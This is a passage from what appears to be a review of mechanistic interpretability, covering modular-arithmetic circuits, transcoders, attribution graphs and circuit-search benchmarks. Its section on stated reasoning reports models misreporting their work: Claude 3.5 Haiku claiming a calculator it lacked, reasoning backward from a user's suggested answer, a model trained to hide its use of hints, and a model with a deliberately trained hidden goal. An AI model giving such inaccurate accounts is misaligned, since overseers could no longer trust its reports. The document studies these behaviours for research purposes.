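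The account predicts how many frequencies a network needs. If a network picks m frequencies at random, the right answer leads every other by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, whenever

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For n = 113, δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the right-hand side is 3.9, so four frequencies are enough. Squaring n to 12,769 raises the number only to eight. When the researchers trained networks with moduli of very different sizes, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of n. They also replaced neurons with simple waves fitted to their activations, and the networks remained accurate across many training settings and with up to four layers.

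These results support the abstract account, but the clock and the pizza are still different. McCracken and colleagues compare them to programs that carry out the same search method with different data structures, and accept that the circuits can be very different. In transformers with several layers, they also had to add waves that depend on a + b to describe the later neurons. The right level of explanation depends on the question, as with the abstract explanations that Bokulich defends. The abstract algorithm explains why so many networks need only a handful of frequencies. But to predict which sums will fail if a network loses all but one of its circles, we have to know whether it uses the pizza.

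An unsuitable description can also make a familiar algorithm look like a new one. Networks trained to multiply modulo a prime seemed to use nearly every frequency, which researchers took as a sign of a different, less interpretable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this appearance to measuring frequencies with the numbers in an order suited to addition. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 run 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5, so multiplying the numbers only requires adding the exponents. When the numbers are put in this kind of order, the networks turn out to use few frequencies, and their algorithm is addition on a circle. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the trigonometric identities in a very different kind of network, an image generator that receives the numbers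 as pictures.

### Three accounts of combining rearrangements

The other dispute concerns groups. A group is a set of operations in which doing one after another always gives an operation in the set, and every operation can be undone. Addition modulo n is one example, and the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, called S5, are another. The network receives two rearrangements and has to name the single one that has the same effect as doing both. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) points out that the test uses new pairs of rearrangements already seen in training, so a network can succeed only by learning how they combine.

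Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks do this by multiplying matrices, which are square tables of numbers. A representation assigns a matrix to every rearrangement so that multiplying two of the matrices gives the matrix for the combined rearrangement. To score an answer c, the network would multiply the matrices for the two inputs by the matrix that undoes c, then add the numbers on the result's diagonal. For addition on a circle, the matrices are rotations and the total is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the clock is a special case.

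For five objects, the most familiar matrices have a 1 wherever an object moves from one place to another and 0 everywhere else. The diagonal total then counts the objects that end up where they started. After undoing c, that is the number of objects that c puts in the right place. The main representation in Chughtai and colleagues' network is a slightly smaller version of these matrices, whose diagonal total is always one lower. That representation and one that tracks whether a rearrangement takes an odd or even number of swaps together explained 84.8% of the variation in the scores. The researchers also reported finding the product matrices in the neurons' activations.

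*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) repeated the set-up and found no sign of matrix multiplication, except for the odd–even representation, where each matrix is a single number. It found instead that nearly every neuron responds to sets called cosets, such as the 24 rearrangements that move the object in place 5 to place 1. In one example, a neuron adds a value from each input.

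| Place k | Value if the rearrangement done first moves the object in place 5 to k | Value if the rearrangement done second moves the object in k to place 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 4 |
| 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | −2 |
| 5 | 4 | −4 |

If the combined rearrangement moves the object from place 5 to place 1, the object passes through a single place k, so both values come from the same row and cancel. Otherwise, they come from different rows. For example, if the first rearrangement moves the object to place 4 while the second fills place 1 from place 2, the total is 2 + 2 = 4. The neuron then becomes active and lowers the score of every answer that moves the object from place 5 to place 1. It stays inactive when the total is negative, so other neurons have to handle those cases.

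The fit to the scores doesn't distinguish these accounts, because the likelihood ratio in Bayes's rule is close to 1. In Stander and colleagues' version, the network in effect counts how many of these sets contain both c and the right answer. For sets like the one in the example, this is again the number of objects that c puts in the right place.

Stander and colleagues therefore looked at the accounts' other predictions. Across 128 networks trained on S5 and 100 trained on S6, more than 99% of neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, and most hardly varied at all within them. The matrix account doesn't predict this. They also replaced the ReLU rule with the absolute value, so that a neuron would respond to negative totals as well as positive ones. The loss fell from about 2 in a million to less than 1 in a trillion. They found this result strange and thought the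 matrix account would not predict it.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found both accounts incomplete (this is a different team from the Wu and colleagues who replied to Makelov). Chughtai and colleagues had treated the ReLU step as a black box. Stander and colleagues had described single neurons, but many sets of neurons that fit their description would give wrong answers. The new account specifies how the neurons fit together. In the simplest case, there is a neuron for each of the 25 combinations of starting and final place. All 25 neurons use the same five numbers (4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 in the example) and affect the scores equally strongly.

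If the neurons share the same five numbers, the right answer provably gets the highest score. Five neurons can lower each candidate answer's score, one for each object, and each subtracts one of the five numbers from another. If the candidate is right, all five differences are 0 and its score isn't lowered. If it is wrong, the differences aren't all 0, but they still add up to 0 because each number is added once and subtracted once. At least one difference must then be positive, which lowers the wrong answer's score. If each neuron used its own five numbers, the differences would not have to add up to 0 and the proof would fail.

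Wu and colleagues also proved that a neuron's response to one input has this form if and only if it has both properties found in the earlier papers, so each paper had identified something real about single neurons. The new account also explains a puzzle in Chughtai and colleagues' results, where networks learned one representation much more often than another with matrices of the same size. The more common one needs at least 25 neurons, and the other at least 100. Across all the representations of S5, the order from most to least often learned follows the size of the sets used in the new account, not the size of the matrices. This is good evidence for the account because Chughtai and colleagues had published the frequencies before anyone proposed it.

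The interventions were less decisive. When Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network that the coset account couldn't fit, the results went in the same direction. The original results therefore support the coset account only weakly, although different results could have refuted it.

### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

Wu and colleagues tested the accounts with compact proofs, a method that Jason Gross and others introduced in 2024. A program uses an explanation to prove that a network gets at least a certain share of inputs right. It works in four steps:

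1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Work out by how much the right answer leads in the idealised network.
3. Calculate the most by which the real network's scores could reduce that lead.
4. Count the inputs for which the lead is larger than the possible reduction.

If the right answer leads by 10 and the real network's deviations can reduce that lead by at most 7, the real network must be right. If they could reduce it by 12, the network may still be right, but the program can't count that input as correct. Because the program doesn't assume the explanation is true, a false explanation can weaken the guarantee but can't make it false.

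The alternative is brute force: running the network on all 14,400 pairs gives its exact accuracy. A good explanation should make this unnecessary. In the new account, the idealised network's lead is the same for every pair, so one run is enough to find it. With m neurons and N rearrangements, the computation grows as mN² instead of mN³.

On 100 networks trained on S5, brute force took 2.20 seconds on average and the proof based on the new account took 0.75. In 0.75 seconds, brute force could check only about a third of the pairs, so the highest accuracy it could guarantee was about 34%. The proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks. A proof based on a false explanation would be very unlikely to achieve this, because the proof saves time by relying on a regularity that the weights must actually have.

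The average guarantee was only 50.4%, because the program proved close to 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for the rest. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many did not match the explanation, because some neurons didn't share the same numbers or some of the 25 combinations were missing. Without the 45 networks with these faults, the average was 91.7%. But the neurons in all 100 networks had the properties reported in both earlier papers, so checking those properties would not have shown that almost half of the networks worked differently.

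The coset account gave a guarantee of 0% for every network. Wu and colleagues don't treat this as a refutation, because the program has to use the worst case for anything an explanation leaves unspecified, and they may have made it more pessimistic than necessary. So a strong guarantee is much better evidence for an explanation than a weak one is against it. Even a strong guarantee doesn't rule out other explanations that would do as well.

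Researchers have applied similar reasoning to the pizza algorithm. Zhong and colleagues had confirmed, by running every input, that the neurons double the angle, but they had not explained how. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) set out to explain this step. According to Wu and colleagues, each neuron acts like one thin strip under a curve, and the sum of the strips approximates the area. That area equals a constant times the pizza formula, including the factor that depends on a − b. With this explanation, the work needed to bound the network's error grows only in proportion to the size of the network.

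### What decided the disputes

In both disputes, researchers made progress by finding something that the rival explanations predicted differently. Overall fit to the scores did little to separate them, because the clock formula fitted a pizza network fairly well and the matrix and coset accounts implied much the same scores. Reading the weights helped more, particularly for groups, where the decisive question was whether different neurons shared the same numbers. By-products such as the pizza's extra circles helped because they contributed little to the answers, so someone designing an explanation only to produce the right answers would have had no reason to include them.

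Nanda and colleagues' explanation still holds in outline for the network they studied, but training many networks showed that it does not apply to every network that adds modulo a prime. Chughtai and colleagues likewise found that the choice of representations varied between training runs, although they thought the algorithm was always the same.

The papers made fewer advance predictions than their confident tone might suggest. Chughtai et al. and Stander et al. both supported their accounts with ablations and called their understanding complete, but Wu et al. found structure that both had missed. An explanation is more convincing when it predicts something its authors did not use to build it, as McCracken et al.'s account did with the number of frequencies.

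### How far this extends to language models

The language-model studies described so far meet only part of this standard. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger's work on lists probably comes closest. They used patches to separate three mechanisms by their effects, but did not derive the mechanisms from the weights or guarantee anything about untested lists. Wang and colleagues' indirect-object circuit includes evidence from the weights, but later work has revised the roles it assigns to its components.

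Researchers can commit to hypotheses and decision rules in advance when studying models of this size. Mahale did so before the main run on GPT-2 small, and also drafted an abstract for either outcome. But the study tested how stable circuit searches are, not which of two algorithms the model uses. Barez and colleagues cite several recent calls for interpretability claims that others can reproduce and potentially refute, which suggests that these practices are not yet routine.

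Stander and colleagues had three advantages that are usually missing with a language model: they could run every input, the network was small, and mathematicians had already studied the task in depth. Some of these advantages return when researchers study arithmetic in a language model. For example, there are only 10,000 sums of two whole numbers below 100, so they can test the model on all of them. But the model also uses its addition weights for many other tasks, which makes them much harder to interpret than the weights of a network that only adds. Anthropic's account of addition in one of its Claude models therefore relies on a more readable substitute for the model, and researchers have to check separately that the substitute works the same way as the original.

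## Explanations from substitute models and from the model itself

Anthropic's researchers studied addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku using a substitute model. It replaces the original's neurons with units that each respond to a narrower range of inputs, which makes the parts of a circuit easier to label.

### From autoencoders to attribution graphs

The simplest tool of this kind is the sparse autoencoder, a network that researchers train to copy a model's activations using only a few of its many units at a time. If h is the list of activations at some layer, the autoencoder computes

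z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here z records how active each unit is, σ is a function that sets most of those values to 0, and ĥ is the copy. Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b. Each active unit adds one direction to the copy, and researchers treat that direction as a feature. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give the training loss as

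loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α × penalty(z).

The first term is the copying error. The second is a penalty that rises as more units become active, and α sets its weight. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that neither term rewards features that people can understand. Researchers label the features afterwards, usually by looking at the texts that activate them, and a label can fit those texts without capturing what the feature does.

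An autoencoder describes what the activations contain, but not how the model computes them. A transcoder reads the input of an MLP block and predicts the block's output, so it imitates a step of the computation. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) trained transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and used the method to analyse a circuit in GPT-2 small. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, then developed the cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. Its loss is

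loss = Σ ‖y − ŷ‖² + α Σ tanh(c × w × a).

The first sum runs over layers and compares each true MLP output y with the prediction ŷ. The second runs over features, where a is a feature's activation, w is the size of its output weights and c is a constant. Because tanh levels off at 1, a strongly active feature adds about α to the penalty however large its activation, so the penalty is roughly proportional to the number of active features.

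Ameisen and colleagues replaced an 18-layer model's MLP blocks with the largest cross-layer transcoder they had trained for it, which has 10 million features. On prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, the substitute's most likely next token matched the original's 50% of the time. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a substitute for a much smaller model, on a narrower set of prompts. Even perfect agreement would not establish that the mechanisms match, because different algorithms can produce the same outputs, as they can for XOR.

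To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add an error term wherever the transcoder's prediction is wrong. They also freeze the attention patterns (how much each head attends to each token) and the scale of the residual stream at their values from the original run. The substitute's output on that prompt is then identical to the original's because, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains, the error terms make up for whatever the transcoder misses. The outputs would match even with a bad transcoder, so the match is no evidence for the explanation.

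After the freezing, the input to each feature is a plain sum, which the researchers display as an attribution graph. The nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the error terms and the possible outputs. Each edge from a feature has the value

edge = activation of the source × weight from source to target.

Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature. The edge between them contributes 1 to the input of "say Austin". A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so a program removes the nodes and edges with little influence on the output. The smaller graph typically has a tenth as many nodes and explains 20% less of the behaviour. The researchers then group similar features by hand.

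### The right outputs by another route

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from Anthropic, gives a small example of a transcoder that imitates a function by the wrong method. The function is the absolute value, applied separately to each number in a list. The original network computes it with two ReLU neurons per number:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

One neuron handles positive numbers and the other handles negative ones. When Olah trained a transcoder on random inputs, it learned almost exactly these neurons. He then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear again and again in the training data. The transcoder now developed a "datapoint feature", which detects p and produces the memorised answer:

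contribution to the output = p × ReLU(k(p·x) − b)

Here p·x is the sum of the first three numbers in the input x. If k is 1 and b is 2, the feature gives the right answer for p but not for inputs close to it. The table shows only the first three numbers.

| Input | Absolute value | Output of the datapoint feature |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) |
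| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0), so other features must take over |

The sparsity penalty favours memorising p. The original method needs three active features on p, one for each 1, while memorising needs only one. If each active feature adds α to the penalty and p makes up a share r of the data, memorising reduces the average penalty per training example by about 2αr. Consistent with this, Olah found that the product of sparsity pressure and repetition determined whether datapoint features formed. In one experiment, a share of 5% was enough. A real language model has probably memorised some of its training data, and a datapoint feature for that data would be accurate. The feature for p is wrong because the original network treats p like any other input.

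Olah's proposed remedy uses the difference in the table's second row. The Jacobian of a network lists how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Near p, lowering the first input should lower only the first output, but the datapoint feature lowers all three. Olah therefore added a term to the loss:

‖J_original − J_transcoder‖²

Calculating this in full would take a lot of compute, so he estimated it by comparing how the two networks respond to small changes in random directions. The datapoint feature disappeared, but some of the remaining features were slightly distorted.

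This may not work as well on language models. A transcoder can improve its match to the Jacobian spuriously by adding features with large weights that are barely active, because these change the Jacobian with little effect on sparsity. Real models also seem to spread each feature over neurons shared with other features. This blurs the Jacobian, so an exact match may not be desirable. Olah describes the results as preliminary and asks readers to place low confidence in them.

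A transcoder has to predict the original model's activations after every layer, which limits how far its computation can differ from the original's. Olah compares this to requiring two sorting programs to have the same memory contents after every step, which would probably force them to be the same program. Cross-layer transcoders loosen the constraint by letting features skip layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues' graph from ordinary transcoders had a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version collapsed the chain into features in the first layer. That graph is easier to read, but it hid a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthened each other. If the original model contains the loop, the simpler graph is wrong about the mechanism.

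### Checking graphs in the original model

Ameisen and colleagues treat attribution graphs as hypotheses and test them by changing features in the original model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) does this for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to produce the answer. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

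A model that had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin would be unlikely to give that answer. Šekrst and Geld add that the answer comes from the original model, so the test is partly independent of the substitute, although it still uses the transcoder's features. The graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the how-actually explanation has to include this shortcut as well as the two-step route.

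Lindsey and colleagues also studied how the model plans rhymes. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model ended the next line with "rabbit", and features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break. When they injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 poems, the model ended the next line with the injected word in 70% of cases. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems. Either the model doesn't always plan or the transcoder misses some plans.

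Broader checks gave mixed results. Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the graphs' predictions. The rank correlation was 0.72. They also made the same changes in the substitute and original models and compared the downstream effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions). Errors compounded from layer to layer, especially in the size of the effects, so a graph is more reliable for short chains of steps than for long ones.

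Some of the agreement is automatic. If the graph has a direct edge from feature A to feature B, suppressing A will nearly always reduce B, because the researchers calculate B's activation from the same weights they used to calculate the edge. It is more informative to check whether the change carries on to a third feature and to the answer. The tests in the case studies were also easier to pass because the researchers changed whole groups of features at once and usually reported the layer with the largest effect. They often had to set features to negative values to change the answer, perhaps because the features capture only part of the mechanism.

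Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are successes. One reason for the failures is that the graphs take attention patterns as given. For example, the next word after "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" is "Sally". An induction head would find it by looking for what followed the earlier "Aunt", but the graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" raised the score of "Sally". A head that copied from a fixed distance could produce the same graph, so this method can't distinguish the two rival explanations used earlier to illustrate Craver's checklist.

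Error terms can also hide the mechanism. When Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request for malicious software in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused. The graphs also leave out inactive features by default, which matters when the model answers a question because something has switched off its "can't answer" features.

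### Features that change between training runs

One item on Craver's checklist is whether independent methods detect the same part. A weaker requirement is that the same method should find it twice. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 sparse autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the random seed. They counted two features as the same if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but few features were close to that average, because many appeared in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none.

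The unstable features mattered less and mostly responded to surface details such as punctuation and word fragments. Removing them barely affected the copy or the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. But together, the unstable features from one run covered nearly the same subspace, or set of directions, as those from another, so they weren't just noise.

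A three-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose one run learns the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. The highest cosine similarity between directions from the two sets is 2/3, so no feature counts as having reappeared. But both sets span the same space. Hu and colleagues cite the finding as a case where an explanation may be stable at one level and unstable at a lower one.

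The number of features in the substitute model also affects what they represent. Gerasimov and colleagues cite earlier work in which features varied with the size of the autoencoder. Ameisen and colleagues looked for a feature meaning "say 'during'" across twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with that word. No feature was active on all twelve, and features became more specific as the transcoder grew. Sometimes a general feature excludes the cases covered by a more specific one, so that it represents something like "U.S. cities except New York and Los Angeles".

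A claim that the model uses information within some subspace is therefore safer than a claim about one feature in it. Grouping features by hand, as in the attribution graphs, may help for the same reason, but it depends on the researcher's judgement. Stability is only a first test, since the model may never use a stable feature.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In the attribution graph for 36 + 59, the model computes the approximate size of the answer and its last digit in parallel. On one path, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. On the other, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 lead to a feature for sums ending in 5, and the two paths together select 95.

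The "6 + 9" features work like entries in a memorised addition table, and Ameisen and colleagues show why some step of this kind has to exist. A unit that receives a value u(a) from the first number and v(b) from the second is active when their sum is positive. Suppose one such unit is active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Then

[u(1) + v(4)] + [u(2) + v(3)] > 0.

The same four values can be regrouped as [u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)], so at least one of these brackets is positive too. The unit must then also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. So no unit, whether a neuron in the original or a feature in the transcoder, can detect a sum in a single step.

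Lindsey and colleagues found the "6 + 9" feature active in very different texts. In one, the model had to predict the year of a journal volume, and the feature combined a volume number ending in 6 with a year ending in 9, the year before the journal was founded. Replacing it with a "9 + 9" feature changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature has a stable role, but the paths may still be one description among several. Other researchers have found language models adding with a version of the clock algorithm, and Ameisen and colleagues think their own results are compatible with it.

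When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, "carried the 1, then added the tens". Carrying would give the right answer, so this is a how-possibly explanation, but it is weak evidence that the model actually carried. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training data, many of which describe carrying. The model would probably have given the same reply whichever method it used, which puts the likelihood ratio close to 1.

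The interventions are better evidence, but not all of them distinguish the model's method from the written method of carrying. When the researchers suppressed the features for a final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9. Carrying would also produce 98, since 39 + 59 = 98. Suppressing the path for the last digit left the path for the approximate size mostly intact, which is stronger evidence against carrying, because in the written method the tens depend on the carry.

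A sharper test would remove the carry by replacing the "6 + 9" features with features for "1 + 2". Carrying would then give 83, because nothing would be added to 3 + 5 in the tens column, while the parallel paths should give 93, the number near 92 that ends in 3. Such predictions may not hold exactly. Suppressing the features for a final 9 should have given 92 if the model then added 6 and 6, but it gave 91.

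### Whether stated reasoning matches the cause

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Unlike an explanation given afterwards, these written steps can be part of the mechanism, because the model reads them as it continues. In one of three cases that Lindsey and colleagues compared, Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for the square root of 0.64 and carried out the steps it wrote. In another, it was asked for the cosine of 23423, which it can't work out directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation.

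In the third case, the model had to find the same cosine and multiply it by 5, and the user suggested that the answer was 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, and the graph showed that it had got this by dividing the suggested 4 by 5. Suppressing the features for "4" or for dividing by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model changed its written reasoning to arrive at the new one. In the square-root problem, changing the suggestion made no difference to the result.

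In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar trained a one-billion-parameter model to use hints without mentioning them. It answered 98% of multiple-choice questions correctly with hints and 38% without, but its reasoning never mentioned a hint. The hint therefore made the difference on at least 60% of the questions. The experiment shows that plausible reasoning can completely omit the main cause of an answer, but not how often this happens in models that weren't trained to do it.

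Šekrst and Geld cite studies from 2023 and 2025 in which models that had not received such training also acted on hints without mentioning them. They also cite experiments that cut the written reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, after which the answer often stayed the same. This suggests the answer didn't depend on the written steps. But these experiments have the same weakness as ablating a head, since a model might use the steps when they are intact and find the answer another way when they are damaged.

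People's explanations of their own choices raise a similar problem. In a 2005 experiment that Šekrst and Geld describe, participants picked the more attractive of two faces, and the researchers sometimes secretly swapped the photographs. Many participants then gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. The researchers could tell these explanations were wrong only because they had a separate record of the choice.

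### Translating activations into words

A newer approach is to train a model to describe activations directly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model under study. One turns an activation h into a short English text, and the other turns the text back into an activation ĥ. Training rewards the pair for a small error ‖h − ĥ‖². The score is

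variance explained = 1 − average error / average error when always guessing the mean activation.

The describers for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8. A text can score well without being readable or true. To keep the text readable, the researchers first train both copies on summaries written by Claude, then penalise the describer for departing from that style.

Šekrst and Geld argue that a description can identify an activation without explaining it. Suppose a description mentions words such as "sorry" and includes the claim that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The mention of "sorry" may be enough to rebuild the activation. If so, the description could score nearly as well with that claim replaced by one that the model is estimating the reader's social class.

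*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, tested something close to this with Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers trained one describer in the usual way and started training another on summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with false statements.

| | Usual summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Claims about the text rated true at the start | 21% | 0.08% |
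| Claims about the text rated true at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The second describer did almost as well even though it got nearly everything wrong. This may be partly because even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. A describer trained only on the final paragraph of the summaries, which deals with that word, still reached 0.67. Training did remove material that didn't help. When the researchers added a demand for the destruction of Carthage to every summary, the demand disappeared within 100 steps.

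Qwen2.5-7B is small, and the post reports higher accuracy for Anthropic's describer for Claude Opus 4.6. Its claims were right 64% of the time about the theme of a text, 28% about people or things in it and 24% about details. Yet it explained less of the variance (0.61), so explaining more variance doesn't mean giving truer descriptions. The accuracy figures also cover only claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. Claims about what the model is doing with the text are harder to check.

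Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept much of this. They look for recurring themes in the descriptions and seek other evidence before relying on what they read. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions suggested that it was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers then found faulty training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. For the poem about the carrot, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and turned the original and edited descriptions back into activations. Adding the difference to the model's activations changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

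The evidence is weaker for the claim that matters most for safety, that descriptions reveal when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. The descriptions mentioned testing more often in test conversations than in real ones, and less often when the researchers made the tests more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that the same would happen if the activation recorded only that a prompt looked artificial. Odd-looking requests from real users would help separate the two explanations, if the model had other signs that the requests were real.

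Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave the descriptions to automated auditors investigating a model with a hidden goal. These auditors found the cause of the model's misbehaviour more often than auditors with other tools, sometimes without seeing the model's training data. In this case the researchers could check the answer because the developers had deliberately trained the goal into the model.

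## Checking methods on networks whose mechanism is known

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a chip that engineers already understand, to test whether these methods can reveal how a system works. They simulated all 3,510 transistors of the chip, which came from the 1970s Atari games console, and treated three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as its behaviours.

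They first removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the other 385 stopped some games but not others. The transistors form simple general-purpose parts, such as adders, and a game presumably fails if it needs the damaged part while starting up. A researcher who didn't know this might wrongly conclude that the chip contains Donkey Kong transistors.

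Jonas and Kording then measured tuning curves, which plot a unit's activity against some property of the outside world. The activity of a few transistors depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn. They knew that the five transistors they plotted had no direct connection with brightness, and they think the pattern probably came from differences between stages of the game. Many researchers who found the same pattern in brain cells would say that the cells represent brightness.

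A third method tests whether the past activity of one region helps to predict the activity of another. When the chip ran Donkey Kong, the method wrongly indicated communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently. When the chip ran Pitfall, it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. Jonas and Kording could recognise both errors only because they had the chip's design.

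For circuits, two measures capture these errors:

precision = true edges reported / all edges reported

recall = true edges reported / all true edges

If the true circuit has ten edges and a search returns eight, six of which are correct, precision is 75% and recall is 60%. In an ordinary language model, nobody knows which edges belong to the true circuit, so neither figure can be calculated. The share of behaviour a circuit recovers can't replace them, because a how-possibly explanation can recover all of it.

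### Building a network around a circuit

One way to get a network with a known mechanism is to compile a program into its weights. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that does this for transformers, turning operations on single tokens into MLP blocks and operations that move information between tokens into attention heads. One program calculates the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". Given "xacx", an MLP block marks each x with 1 and every other token with 0, giving 1, 0, 0, 1. An attention head then averages the marks up to each position, giving 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

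Each variable in a compiled network has its own part of the residual stream, and most weights are zero. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) thought this too unrealistic for testing methods, so in *InterpBench* they used compiled networks as templates and trained new transformers to follow the same circuits. Their procedure assigns each step of a circuit to an attention head or MLP block, swaps activations between inputs, and penalises the network if its output differs from the circuit's prediction.

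Swapping only the assigned components can miss effects of the other components. Suppose the circuit computes v = 3x and outputs v + 2. A network could have three units, A = 3x, B = x and C = −x, and output A + B + C + 2. B and C cancel, so every swap of A has the predicted result. But copying B from a run with x = 2 into a run with x = 1 changes the output from 5 to 6, even though B isn't in the circuit. Gupta and colleagues therefore also penalise any change in output when they swap a component outside the circuit.

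InterpBench contains 86 of these networks. On the validation data for the 16 main ones, every swap inside the circuit had the predicted effect and no swap outside it changed the answer. The circuit may still be an imperfect ground truth, because setting components outside it to zero affected the output. The training allows such components to make a constant contribution, which zero ablation removes.

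### How many true edges the searches find

Researchers usually grade circuit searches by AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen true edge ranks above a randomly chosen false one. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores about 0.5.

Gupta and colleagues found that ACDC, which patches edges one after another, did clearly better than subnetwork probing, which trains a set of on/off switches. An earlier comparison using circuits found by hand had not shown either method to be better. Edge attribution patching, a faster method that estimates the effect of each patch from a gradient, did poorly, but a version that averages several gradients did about as well as ACDC.

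Suppose a patch lowers an activation from 3 to 0, and the output equals the activation but can't exceed 1. The output then falls from 1 to 0. The gradient at 3 is 0, so the fast method estimates no effect. Between 3 and 0, the gradient is 0 for two thirds of the way and 1 for the last third, so its average is 1/3. Multiplying this by the change of 3 gives the correct answer of 1. Gupta and colleagues also noticed that their networks had very small gradients, possibly because they had trained the networks to perfect scores, so some of the fast method's errors may come from the benchmark.

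In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) reran these methods on 16 cases. They first removed duplicates, because 48 of the 84 InterpBench networks they considered had the same circuit as one of eight others. The table gives medians, with precision and recall for circuits no larger than the true one.

| Method | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.98 | 71% | 56% |
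| Attribution patching, averaged gradients | 0.98 | 58% | 58% |
| Attribution patching, one gradient | 0.96 | 60% | 59% |
| Subnetwork probing, edges | 0.86 | 50% | 47% |
| Subnetwork probing, components | 0.85 | 50% | 36% |

Even the best methods missed more than 40% of the true edges, despite near-perfect AUROC. This can happen because true edges are rare. Suppose 15 of a network's 262 edges are true, and 12 false edges rank above all of them. Each true edge still outranks 235 of the 247 false ones, so AUROC is 0.95. But only three of the 15 highest-ranked edges are true, so precision is 20%.

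Tan and colleagues also trained a new search method on networks with known circuits to recognise true edges in unfamiliar networks. Its median AUROC was 0.946, but its precision was only 53% and its recall 46%.

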